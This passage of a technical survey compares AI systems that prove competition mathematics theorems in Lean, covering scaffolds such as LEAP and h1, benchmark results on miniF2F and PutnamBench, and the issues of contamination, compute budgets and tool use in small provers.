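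For the third model, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on training problems from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. The small provers in the previous section gained only a few points from reinforcement learning. Success on training problems overstates the benefit, but the model also kept improving on a separate set of 200 undergraduate competition problems. It may have gained more than the small provers because it was also learning to use its tools during this stage, which a model that writes each proof in one go doesn't need to do.

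### The loop around a general model

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general model can do all of this without a specialized prover. In the main experiments, the LEAP scaffold sends every language model call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

LEAP first attempts a direct proof, in which Gemini writes an informal argument and translates it into Lean. If Lean reports errors, Gemini revises the code using a search engine for Mathlib. AxProverBase, the simple scaffold from the first section, does little more than this.

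If the direct attempt fails, Gemini writes what the paper calls a blueprint, an informal plan that reduces the goal to lemmas, and turns it into a Lean sketch. LEAP allows `sorry` only in the lemmas, so if Lean accepts the sketch, the goal follows from them. A language model then reviews the plan and rejects it if the lemmas look irrelevant or no easier than the goal. If the plan passes, LEAP applies the whole procedure to each lemma.

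LEAP records its goals, plans and lemmas in a graph. A goal can have several plans and needs only one to succeed, but a plan succeeds only when all its lemmas have proofs. AlphaProof's tree has the same structure, with tactics in place of plans, but LEAP's plans can share lemmas, so a lemma that appears in two plans needs only one proof. Gemini can also add lemmas that no current plan uses but a later one might. LEAP rejects any addition that would make the graph circular, since otherwise two lemmas could each be used to prove the other.

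The review step guards against logically valid plans that make no progress. Kung and colleagues removed it and ran LEAP on one of the hardest problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. In one run, Gemini turned a goal into a new lemma by replacing its terms with their definitions. To prove that lemma, it put the original terms back, which produced the original goal under a new name. Lean accepted each step because each statement followed from the next. LEAP failed in all eight runs without the reviewer, but needed two runs to succeed with it. Because the test used a single problem, it illustrates the danger but is a poor measure of how common it is.

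### One problem through the loop

One problem that LEAP solved starts with an endless list of integers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, where c₀ is not zero. The task is to show that for some k, the polynomial

c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c_k xᵏ

has fewer than k distinct real roots. A polynomial of degree k never has more than k roots, so the claim is that this list cannot reach the maximum for every k.

Gemini's approach was to compute K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and choose a k that is at least 2 and larger than K. If the polynomial had k distinct real roots, k would be at most K, a contradiction.

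The Lean sketch expresses this with four lemmas:

1. The chosen k is at least 2.
2. The chosen k is larger than K.
3. If the polynomial does not have fewer than k distinct real roots, it has exactly k of them and its degree is k.
4. If k is at least 2 and the polynomial has degree k and exactly k distinct real roots, then k is at most K.

Lean confirmed that the theorem follows from these lemmas in only a few lines. The first two are trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in the fourth.

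So the fourth lemma got its own blueprint. For each root, it multiplies c_k by all the other roots and squares the result. This gives k numbers, and some algebra shows that they add up to K. Their product is the square of a nonzero integer, so it is at least 1. The average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so the average here is also at least 1, and the total K is at least k. For example, 2 − 3x + x² has roots 1 and 2, so the two squares are 4 and 1, and their sum matches K = 9 − 4 = 5.

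The blueprint splits this argument into seven smaller lemmas. Five of them are general facts about collections of numbers and don't mention polynomials. For example, one states that the sum of the squares equals the square of the sum minus twice the sum of the products of pairs. Lemmas like this are short enough to prove directly, and because they are general, other branches of the graph can use them. Once every lemma has a proof, the sketches combine into a complete proof of the theorem, with no `sorry` left.

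### LEAP's results

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems that Lean experts translated by hand. The problems are split evenly into a Basic set and a harder Advanced set. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

| System | Budget per problem | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 attempts | 3 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
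| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 128 attempts | 6 | 1 | 7 (12%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 runs | 13 | 7 | 20 (33%) |
| Aristotle | 2 runs | 23 | 6 | 29 (48%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 runs | 23 | 13 | 36 (60%) |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 runs | 25 | 17 | 42 (70%) |

According to the paper's summary, LEAP raises general models' success rate from under 10% to 70%. The lower figure fits Gemini's average single-attempt success rate of 4.6% on the Basic set and 0.2% on the Advanced set. But LEAP calls the model many times per problem, so the 12% that Gemini solved with 128 attempts is a fairer baseline. The improvement is still very large. Of the 18 problems LEAP missed, 12 were in geometry, which is awkward to express in Lean, and six were in combinatorics.

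The scaffold seems to help mainly with writing Lean. When Kung and colleagues gave Gemini a correct informal proof of each problem and asked it only to translate the proof into Lean, it solved only 7 with 128 attempts. Lean's error messages helped more. On the Basic set, Gemini solved 6 problems with 128 separate attempts, but 11 with one attempt and up to 20 revisions.

Goedel-Prover-V2-32B went from 3 problems to 2 in the same comparison, and Kung and colleagues conclude that it does not benefit from feedback. This is surprising because its developers trained it to correct its own mistakes. However, the evidence is weak because the second test allowed about a sixth as many proofs as the first. A fair comparison would give the prover 21 separate attempts, and it might have solved fewer than two problems that way. Still, feedback did not raise the small prover's score as it did Gemini's.

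Sharing lemmas also helped. A version of LEAP that kept a separate tree for each plan solved 34 of the 60 problems, eight fewer than the full system. The choice of scaffold mattered even more. Numina-Lean-Agent, which is more loosely organized, solved fewer than half as many problems as LEAP with the same Gemini model. However, Kung and colleagues had to adapt it to run on one model because its developers had designed it for two.

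LEAP also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, where Aristotle solved nine and neither Gemini alone nor Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved any. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that edits proof sketches and calls the specialized prover AlphaProof on the subgoals, resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. LEAP later proved the same nine without AlphaProof, so the specialized prover was not essential for those problems. Kung and colleagues report no results for the other 344, so this does not show that LEAP is as good overall as AlphaProof Nexus.

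### What these reports leave out

Reports like these are good evidence that a system found a proof. Harmonic and Google have published their Lean files, so anyone can compile them and check that the statements match the original problems. The reports are much weaker evidence about why a system succeeded, which readers would need to know to judge whether a small model could do the same work.

These results can't show how large a model needs to be, because information on model size is incomplete. Google does not disclose how many parameters Gemini 3.1 Pro has, and Harmonic says only that Aristotle's model has more than 200 billion. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues list neither a parameter count nor a fixed total budget for the first version of Seed-Prover.

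Training data also complicates the comparison. The problems behind Lean-IMO-Bench were already public in ordinary language, so Gemini may have seen solutions to some of them. Gemini did not benefit from correct informal proofs when it worked alone, which suggests that remembered solutions would not have helped it much either. They might have helped more inside LEAP, which can break a known argument into manageable pieces. Other teams had also reported complete sets of Lean proofs for the 2025 Putnam problems before LEAP solved them. Earlier exposure is less of a concern for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems in the same month that students sat the exam.

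Compute budgets are the hardest to compare. On PutnamBench, AlphaProof solved 56% with 500 TPU-days per problem, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% with 10 days per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip. The chips differ, so the 50-to-1 ratio means little, although Seed-Prover 1.5 was probably much more efficient. In the LEAP study, the general model and the small prover each got 128 attempts, while the agents got two runs of no fixed length. LEAP reportedly used between about 140,000 and 10 million tokens per problem on the 2025 Putnam. Jiang and colleagues argue that an improvement can be credited to a scaffold only after tests with equal budgets that count every model call, tool call and checker run. The LEAP study did not equalize budgets this way, so some of the gap between 12% and 70% may come from extra computation rather than from how LEAP organizes it.

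## Published scores on competition mathematics

Most published comparisons between small provers and frontier systems use one of two benchmarks, and the results differ widely between them. On miniF2F, which contains school competition problems, the best small open prover was seven points short of a perfect score by June 2026. On PutnamBench, which contains university competition problems, the same prover solved 93 of 672, and several other systems had solved all 672 by September.

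### miniF2F

miniF2F has 488 Lean statements, half for validation and half for testing, so published scores refer to 244 problems. They come from school contests, ranging from the American AMC and AIME up to the IMO. The translations into Lean have needed a lot of correction. Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Numina Fuse*, cite a review that found mismatches with the original problems in more than half of the statements. Recent papers tend to use corrected versions, so older scores may refer to slightly different problems.

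The scores below come from *Pythagoras-Prover*, the survey by Jiang and colleagues, and results collected in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the EasyProver agent.

| Date | System | Score | Budget and tools | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts | Open |
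| Jul 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Repeated refinement, no fixed total | Closed |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 90.2% | 8,192 attempts | Open |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 92.6% | 1,024 attempts with self-correction | Open |
| Sep 2025 | Hilbert (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B) | 99.2% | Hundreds of calls to each model on harder problems | Partly open |
| Jun 2026 | Pythagoras-4B | 89.8% | 2,048 attempts | Open |
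| Jun 2026 | Pythagoras-32B | 93.0% | 2,048 attempts | Open |
| By Sep 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 100% | Budget set in tokens, with Lean as a tool | Open |
| Oct 2026 | EasyProver (Claude Fable 5) | 99.6% | One agent run | Closed |

Size made little difference among the provers that write whole proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, Pythagoras-4B scored 86.1% and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model scored 82.4%. Extra attempts also made little difference by 2026. Pythagoras-32B solved about 219 problems with 32 attempts per problem and 227 with 2,048.

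### PutnamBench

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains formal statements translated by hand from problems in the Putnam competition, where the median score is typically zero out of 120. The benchmark began with 640 Lean statements and now has 672. Some papers used versions with 657 or 660, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with later ones.

One of the easiest problems asks for a proof that every composite number equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. If the number is ab, with a and b both greater than 1, then x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 satisfy this. GPT-4o found these values in 2024, and Lean's automatic tactics did the remaining algebra. GPT-4o solved no other Lean problem, with ten attempts at each. Together, all the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried solved less than 1% of the benchmark.

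About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so evaluators can either give the system the answer or make the system find it. Giving the answer can remove the hardest part of a problem, and many of the published scores are for this easier version.

Hilbert, built by researchers at Apple and UC San Diego, held the record with 462 problems solved until Aleph, a closed system from the company Logical Intelligence, solved 637 in December 2025. Aleph had solved 668 by 6 January 2026 and all 672 by 25 August, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026).

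When Asher and colleagues checked the live leaderboard on 30 September, five entries had a score of 672: Aleph, Humanfia, Forall, NEAR AI and Midas Prover. Only Midas Prover had worked without being given the answers. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanfia's system, HOA, and *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes Forall.

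| Date | System | Solved | Budget and tools | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts | Open | *Pythagoras-Prover* |
| Jul 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | Budget unclear | Closed | *Pythagoras-Prover*, Ganguly and colleagues |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts with self-correction | Open | *Pythagoras-Prover* |
| Sep 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 1,840 attempts, with Lean feedback | Partly open | Ganguly and colleagues, Logical Intelligence |
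| Jun 2026 | Pythagoras-32B | 93 | 2,048 attempts | Open | *Pythagoras-Prover* |
| 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | Budget set in tokens, with Lean as a tool | Open | Mistral AI |
| Aug 2026 | Aleph | 672 | Agent, with higher spending limits for unsolved problems | Closed | Logical Intelligence |
| By Sep 2026 | HOA (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 672 | Agent with a separate reviewer | Closed | Zhang and colleagues |
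| By Sep 2026 | Forall (Claude Opus 5) | 672 | One agent run with a separate reviewer | Closed | Lwin |
| By Sep 2026 | NEAR AI (DeepSeek V4) | 672 | Not recorded | Open | Asher and colleagues |
| Oct 2026 | EasyProver (Claude Fable 5) | 669 | One agent run | Closed | Ganguly and colleagues |

"Open" on a leaderboard can refer to the scaffold, the model or both. Zhang and colleagues mark HOA as open source because anyone can download the scaffold, but its perfect score depends on a closed OpenAI model. Asher and colleagues list only one of the five entries with perfect scores, NEAR AI's, with an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek V4 is a large model. Its Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as Pythagoras-32B, but the leaderboard record does not include the version NEAR AI used.

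The scaffold probably contributed a lot to that result too. Zhang and colleagues ran HOA with several models on 50 PutnamBench problems, and in provisional results DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only 13. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, solved 47, but it is even larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Leanstral 1.5 is also open, but it is much smaller and specialized in Lean, so it is a better candidate for a capable prover that outsiders can inspect. It solved 587 problems, over six times as many as Pythagoras-32B. In October, Zhang and colleagues listed 658 for an open Mistral prover, which may reflect a newer version or a larger budget.

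### Newer contests

PutnamBench stops at 2023, so more recent contests are a useful check on whether its scores carry over to new problems. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's closed system had proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the time the 2025 contest ended on 6 December, and it proved the other four over the following days. Its proof of problem A1 took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens and ran to 652 lines.

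EasyProver later matched LEAP by solving all 12. Hilbert solved four when Kung and colleagues tested it, compared with none for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone.

Axiom Math also translated the six problems of the 2026 IMO into Lean. AxiomProver and EasyProver each proved all six, and so did HOA with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3. Kimi K3 solved only four when Zhang and colleagues ran it in an ordinary coding tool instead of the HOA scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six in both. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ganguly and colleagues tested a small specialized prover on these problems.

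### Why the two benchmarks disagree

One reason is that a prover scoring 93% on miniF2F can trail a perfect system by only seven points, even if it would do far worse on harder problems. miniF2F also resembles the training data more closely than the Putnam does. Pythagoras's hardest training problems came from collections that include AMC, AIME and Olympiad questions, while the Putnam covers undergraduate subjects such as analysis and abstract algebra.

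Proof length matters as well. Aleph's accepted proofs on PutnamBench averaged 924 lines and 18 lemmas or theorems, and the longest had 7,598 lines. Pythagoras has at most 30,000 tokens for each attempt, including its reasoning, so it could not write the longest of these proofs at all. (Agents often write longer proofs than a problem needs, so shorter ones may exist.)

Long proofs are much harder than short ones for a system that must write them in one go. Suppose a prover gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. A proof with m steps is then correct with probability (1/2)^m. For a three-step proof this is 1 in 8, and 32 attempts would include a success almost 99% of the time. For an 18-step proof it is 1 in 262,144, and even 2,048 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of success. A system that checked each step separately and retried only the failures would need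 about 36 single-step attempts on average to complete the 18-step proof.

Real steps vary in difficulty, and the calculation assumes that someone has already found a good way to divide the proof. But it shows how the same prover can do very well on short proofs and badly on long ones.

Much of the PutnamBench gap therefore comes from some systems being able to check and repair their work as they go. In the provisional 50-problem test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3 problems without tools and 46 in a coding tool. Developers of general models now routinely allow such tools in testing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes formal mathematics tests that gave the model the Lean compiler, a search engine and up to 500 tool calls. By contrast, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score of 47 came from separate attempts at whole proofs.

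Tools don't explain the whole gap, because a model also has to be good enough to use them well. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only 86 problems even though it could use Lean's error messages to correct its proofs. With the same coding tool, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46 of the 50 problems and Kimi K3 solved 4.

### Contamination and altered problems

Contest problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In 2024, Tsoukalas and colleagues argued that direct contamination of PutnamBench was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. That argument no longer holds because copies of the benchmark now include reference solutions, which Lwin had to keep away from the agent during testing. Informal solutions were available from the start, and Ganguly and colleagues cannot rule out that Claude Fable 5 had seen some, because its training cutoff is not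 public.

Using new contests reduces the risk of contamination but does not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues present the 2026 contests as free of leakage, although they acknowledge that they cannot rule out contamination because closed models' training data is not fully documented.

Contamination makes the score a worse guide to how a system will handle unfamiliar problems, such as safety proofs about new software, although the accepted proofs are still valid.

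The Pythagoras developers tested for memorization by altering miniF2F. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write five variants of each test problem, for example by simplifying it, generalizing it or changing its numbers. They kept the two that differed most from the original according to an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Every prover they tested scored lower on the resulting 488 statements, called MiniF2F-ALF, than on miniF2F.

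| Prover | miniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F-ALF, 32 attempts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 |

These drops are small, so memorizing the exact statements can't account for most of the miniF2F scores. The drops may not come from memorization at all, since some variants are probably harder than the originals. Some may also be false, and therefore unprovable, because the developers checked that each variant was well formed, which doesn't guarantee that it is true.

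The test does not show whether the provers can handle unfamiliar mathematics, because the variants still belong to the same families of problems. It also favours the Pythagoras models, which trained on variants made in much the same way. Even so, the paper's claim that the Pythagoras models are less sensitive to such changes than the other provers holds only for the 4B model. Pythagoras-32B lost slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B.

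### Limits of leaderboard comparisons

Attempts are a poor unit of computation. On PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 57 problems with 32 self-correcting attempts, while Pythagoras-32B solved 48 with 32 ordinary ones. But a self-correcting attempt can include three rounds of writing, and in the later rounds the model must also process its earlier proof and Lean's errors. The Pythagoras developers estimate the work in each round as

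ma + a(a + 1)/2

where m is the number of tokens the model starts with and a is the number it writes. The formula counts how many earlier tokens the model has to take into account as it writes each new one. An average Pythagoras attempt has m = 285 and a = 18,742, which gives about 181 million. Goedel's three rounds come to about 1,060 million, so one self-correcting attempt costs nearly as much as six ordinary ones. At roughly equal cost by this measure, Pythagoras-32B solved 88 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86. (The formula ignores the size of the model, so it does not measure the full cost of running either prover.)

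Agents differ even more in cost. Logical Intelligence gave Aleph up to $100 per problem, then retried the unsolved ones with limits of $300 and $1,000, and allowed another $500 each for the last few. Running the whole benchmark cost $49,714. Lwin reached the same score with Forall for $3,169.

Developers also choose what to enter and when. PutnamBench requires a paper describing the general method, but it has no common budget, and developers don't have to publish disappointing runs. ProofBench, a set of more advanced problems, has stricter rules. According to Epoch AI, its 100 test problems are private, models get up to 40 turns on each, and its operator, Vals AI, chooses a single reasoning-effort setting for each model.

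When a system's score is near the maximum, a problem it misses may reflect an error in the benchmark. Myers (2025) suggested on the Lean forum in December that the problems no AI had solved might be mistranslated. Logical Intelligence later reported that Aleph had found translation errors in 28 PutnamBench problems, about 4% of the total, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. Earlier systems had worked with some of those faulty statements.

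PutnamBench can no longer rank the strongest systems, because too many of them have solved every problem. It is still hard enough to measure progress in small provers that write whole proofs, since the best of them still had 579 problems unsolved in June 2026.

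## Experiments that change the model and hold the rest fixed

Leaderboard entries usually differ in model, scaffold and budget. A few experiments change only one of these. They show that a larger or stronger model helps, but that its lead over another model can grow, shrink or reverse when the scaffold changes.

### Two sizes of the same prover

Pythagoras-4B outscored DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover on miniF2F, but the two were released 14 months apart and trained on different data. Comparing a small and a large model from the same developer removes much of these differences. The scores below, collected in *Pythagoras-Prover*, all come from tests that allowed 32 attempts per problem.

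| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain in points | Reduction in unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras | 4B: 86.1% | 32B: 89.8% | 3.7 | 27% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B: 84.6% | 32B: 88.1% | 3.5 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B: 75.6% | 671B: 82.4% | 6.8 | 28% |
| Kimina-Prover | 8B: 77.9% | 70B: 84.0% | 6.1 | 28% |

The larger model solves more problems in all four comparisons. The gains are only 9 to 17 problems out of 244, but each reduces the number of unsolved problems by about a quarter.

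Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts favours the larger one, because it uses more computation per token. For ordinary dense models, computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so 32 attempts by Pythagoras-32B take about as much computation as 256 by Pythagoras-4B. Even so, the 4B model scored only 88.1% with 1,024 attempts and needed 2,048 to reach 89.8%. DeepSeek's 7B prover scored 82.0% with 8,192 attempts, still just below the 671B model's score with 32. For the Pythagoras pair at least, using the larger model was a better use of computation than making more attempts with the smaller one.

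These comparisons don't isolate size completely. DeepSeek's and Kimina's smaller models learned from larger ones, and each Pythagoras model learned from its own proofs in the last stage of training. The Goedel pair comes closest, since its developers trained two sizes of Qwen3 the same way. All four comparisons provide little evidence about long proofs, where the gap between small provers and frontier systems is widest.

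### Several models in AxProverBase

Requena and colleagues designed AxProverBase so that they could swap its parts. In each round, the model can run one batch of searches in Mathlib or on the web before writing a complete proof. If Lean accepts the proof, a second language model checks that the theorem is unchanged and looks for cheating. If either check fails, the first model gets the feedback and tries again.

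Requena and colleagues first added the parts one at a time when they tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. Error feedback helped most, but a model that saw only its last attempt tended to repeat older mistakes. A longer memory gave the second-largest gain. They tried two versions of it, one containing the last five attempts in full and the other a page of notes that the model rewrites after every failure. With the notes, the model proved 7% more theorems on average, at a 20% lower total cost and with half the variation between runs. The search tools helped least.

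The next experiment kept the full loop, with up to 50 rounds, and changed the model. It compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and cheaper Sonnet 4.5 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. All four solved around 5% of the problems without the loop, with 20 attempts each. With the loop, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models.

Part of the reason was bad imports. A Lean file begins by importing the parts of Mathlib it needs, and the Gemini models often tried to import files that had moved or never existed. Bad imports accounted for 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 1.1% for Sonnet and 0.4% for Opus. If 56% of a run's 50 rounds fail this way, 22 are left for the mathematics.

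Opus also made better use of extra reasoning than Sonnet did. Raising Opus's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens per answer helped as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost less. Sonnet stopped improving at about 10,000 tokens. With the higher limit, Opus solved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench in a single run, about four times Goedel-Prover-V2's share, and it also did well on algebra and category theory. Web access may have helped with the Putnam problems, since their informal solutions are public.

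Requena and colleagues conclude that a scaffold amplifies the differences between models, because stronger models gain more from it. Their data fit this, but the four models' equal scores without the loop are weak evidence that the models were equally capable, because a test on which every model solves only about five problems in a hundred is too hard to separate them. The loop may have exposed differences that an easier test would have shown without it.

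### The same problems in a different loop

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) reran the 100 problems in two loops, AxProverBase and their own, also called h1. In AxProverBase the model rewrites the whole proof each round. In h1 it makes small edits to a single file, and Lean compiles the file after every edit. The model can search Mathlib or test a fragment of code at any point. After a fixed number of turns, or when the checker rejects a finished proof, a language model summarizes the work so far and the loop continues from the same file.

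With a limit of $20 per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 problems in the AxProverBase scaffold and 69 in the h1 scaffold, including all of the original 18. Changing only the scaffold also reversed the ranking of the two models, since Opus 4.5 was ahead of Flash in AxProverBase but solved 61 problems in h1.

The dollar limit was the same in both loops, so it can't explain the reversal alone, although it does favour Flash, whose output costs $3 per million tokens against $25 for Opus. Imports again contributed. They caused 42% of Flash's failed builds in AxProverBase and none in h1, where the file starts with all of Mathlib imported. On one problem from the 1972 Putnam, Flash used up its $20 in AxProverBase on 287 builds, of which 175 failed on imports and 84 on syntax. In h1 it solved the problem for 15 cents, with 20 edits. Much of the original gap between Claude and Gemini therefore seems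 to have come from knowledge of Mathlib's current layout and Lean syntax, which a better interface can partly replace.

Moalla and colleagues also varied the parts of h1, again with Flash. Without any way to search Mathlib, test fragments or inspect definitions, Flash solved 49 problems instead of 69. Restoring any one of the search tools recovered most of the loss. The frequency of summaries mattered about as much. Flash solved 50 problems with a summary after every turn, 72 with one every ten turns, and 60 with one every 200. Most of these settings had only one run, so differences of two or three problems mean little.

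The two loops also accepted proofs by different standards. Moalla and colleagues found 35 proofs, across nine AxProverBase runs, that used `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts compiled code instead of having the kernel check the computation. The checker in h1 rejects such proofs. This difference can't account for a gap of 51 problems, but it shows that comparing scaffolds requires a common definition of "solved".

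Other tests with a fixed model also found large effects. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes an earlier agent that more than doubled Claude Sonnet's score on every dataset. Moalla and colleagues ran the newer Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and it solved 81 of the 100 problems. It solved 95 when h1's Lean tools and instructions replaced the built-in tools, and 99 in h1 itself. Claude Code let the model decide when to stop, and the model often stopped with a proof that the checker then rejected. In h1, a rejection starts another round.

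In *The Three Horsemen*, an unfinished blog report on coding agents, Patel (2025) found instead that extra Lean tools made very little difference on PutnamBench, and noted that Claude hardly used them. Moalla and colleagues had removed the built-in alternatives, which may explain the different result.

So a scaffold can either amplify or shrink the differences between models. It can shrink them by fixing a weakness that only some models have, or by bringing all the strong models close to a perfect score on easy problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.8, for example, each solved 99 of the 100 problems in h1. A good component can also make more difference than a change of model. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the open model Kimi K2 in a fixed loop, on 100 graduate algebra problems. Without retrieval of Mathlib theorems, Sonnet solved four and Kimi solved one, but Kimi solved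 12 with the best retrieval method.

### Weaker Claude models in one planning scaffold

*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) tested three Claude models in a more structured scaffold that, like LEAP, plans a series of lemmas and revises the plan when one fails. The test used four of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

| Theorem | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
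|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 3h 41m, $220.50 | 11h, $111.89 | Unsolved after 12h |
| No. 3 | 1h 52m, $127.28 | 5h 9m, $32.33 | Unsolved after 12h |
| No. 4 | 11m, $10.05 | 17m, $3.37 | 29m, $2.25 |
| No. 7 | 16m, $13.53 | 1h, $12.00 | 4h 34m, $26.24 |

Sonnet proved all four, and Haiku, the smallest model, proved the two short ones. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the results depend substantially on the scaffold and not only on using the strongest model. The test can't establish that, because no model ran without the scaffold. On theorem 7, Haiku needed a plan with nine statements where Opus needed three, so it cost about twice as much despite its far lower price per token.

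The time limit also affects the result. Under FormalQualBench's usual limit of four hours per theorem, Opus would have proved four, Sonnet two and Haiku one. Opus had already proved all four theorems before the test, so the test couldn't measure how the models compare on problems near the limit of Opus's ability.

Planning did make a difference on at least one theorem, a permutation group result named after William Burnside. MerLean-Prover proved it with Opus 4.7 after its plan had grown from 6 statements to 32. Moalla and colleagues gave the same model 11 attempts in h1, costing about $6,000 in total, and all failed. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol then proved it in h1 without a prescribed plan. A better scaffold and a better model can therefore sometimes substitute for each other.

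### Specialized provers in a shared loop

The most important comparison here would put a small specialized prover and a current frontier model in the same agent loop with equal budgets. None of these studies does this with a prover under 10 billion parameters, though three come fairly close.

*APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports the oldest of these experiments. It uses a repair program that works with any model able to write Lean, because the program runs all the tools itself. The program fixes common syntax errors, replaces each broken part of a proof with `sorry`, tries Lean's automatic tactics on the gaps, and asks the model to prove whatever is left. With this program, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B reached 84.9% on miniF2F and a distilled 7B Kimina prover reached 75.0%. OpenAI's small general models of the time, o3-mini and o4-mini, reached 40.2% and 46.7%.

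The small provers scored much higher, though the budgets were unequal. The program drew an average of 63 samples per problem from Goedel and only 8 from o3-mini. The repairs also helped the general models more. o3-mini had scored 24.6% with 32 plain attempts, so it gained at least 15 points, whereas Goedel gained about one. General models at the time often used the syntax of Lean 3, an older and incompatible version, and the program could correct these errors automatically. The result is weak evidence about current frontier models, which write Lean much better.

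More recently, Moalla and colleagues ran Leanstral 1.5, Mistral's Lean specialist, on the 100 PutnamBench problems in h1, a general agent loop. Leanstral was the cheapest of the models compared for solving any number of problems up to 72. Beyond that, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest, and it solved 99. Leanstral's cost is an estimate based on the price of a similar Mistral model, and although Leanstral is cheap to run, it is not small in total parameters. Still, the result suggests that a specialist can work in a general agent loop and compete there on easier problems.

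### Why small provers struggle with tools

Most small provers can't take a general model's place in such a loop, because their training makes them stop using tools. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a version of the general model Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on about 1.8 million formal mathematics examples. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a standard test of calling software functions from 89.4% to 4.6%. Even when explicitly instructed to search Mathlib, the prover wrote a proof without searching.

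Averaging the parameters of the two models, which had helped Goedel's developers preserve variety, did not solve the problem, because skill at Lean declined as tool use came back. Retraining worked much better. Chung and colleagues had Qwen carry out searches, kept the search results, and had Goedel write the final proof. Training on just 100 of these combined examples raised the function-calling score to 83.8%, although the only searches in them were of Mathlib. Goedel had apparently kept the ability to call functions but stopped using it.

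This experiment also isolates the effect of specialized training unusually well, because the general and specialized models have the same origin and size and can use the same search tool. The table shows scores with 32 attempts on miniF2F and ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate problems.

| Model | Uses search | ProofNet | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, fine-tuned only | No | 21.5% | 84.0% |
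| The same, plus 100 tool examples | Yes | 25.8% | 82.0% |
| The same, plus 18,000 tool examples | Yes | 28.0% | 85.3% |

Specialization added about 70 points on school competition problems but only 8 to 15 on undergraduate mathematics. Search helped on ProofNet because it supplied theorems the prover could not recall by name. After training on 100 examples, the prover solved 48 ProofNet problems, and 36 of those proofs used at least one theorem that had never appeared in its output without search.

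The retraining had drawbacks. When no available function suited a request, the retrained model correctly called no function only 21.7% of the time, compared with 80% for Qwen. The final version of Goedel, which had also been through reinforcement learning, scored higher on ProofNet but three to five points lower on miniF2F.

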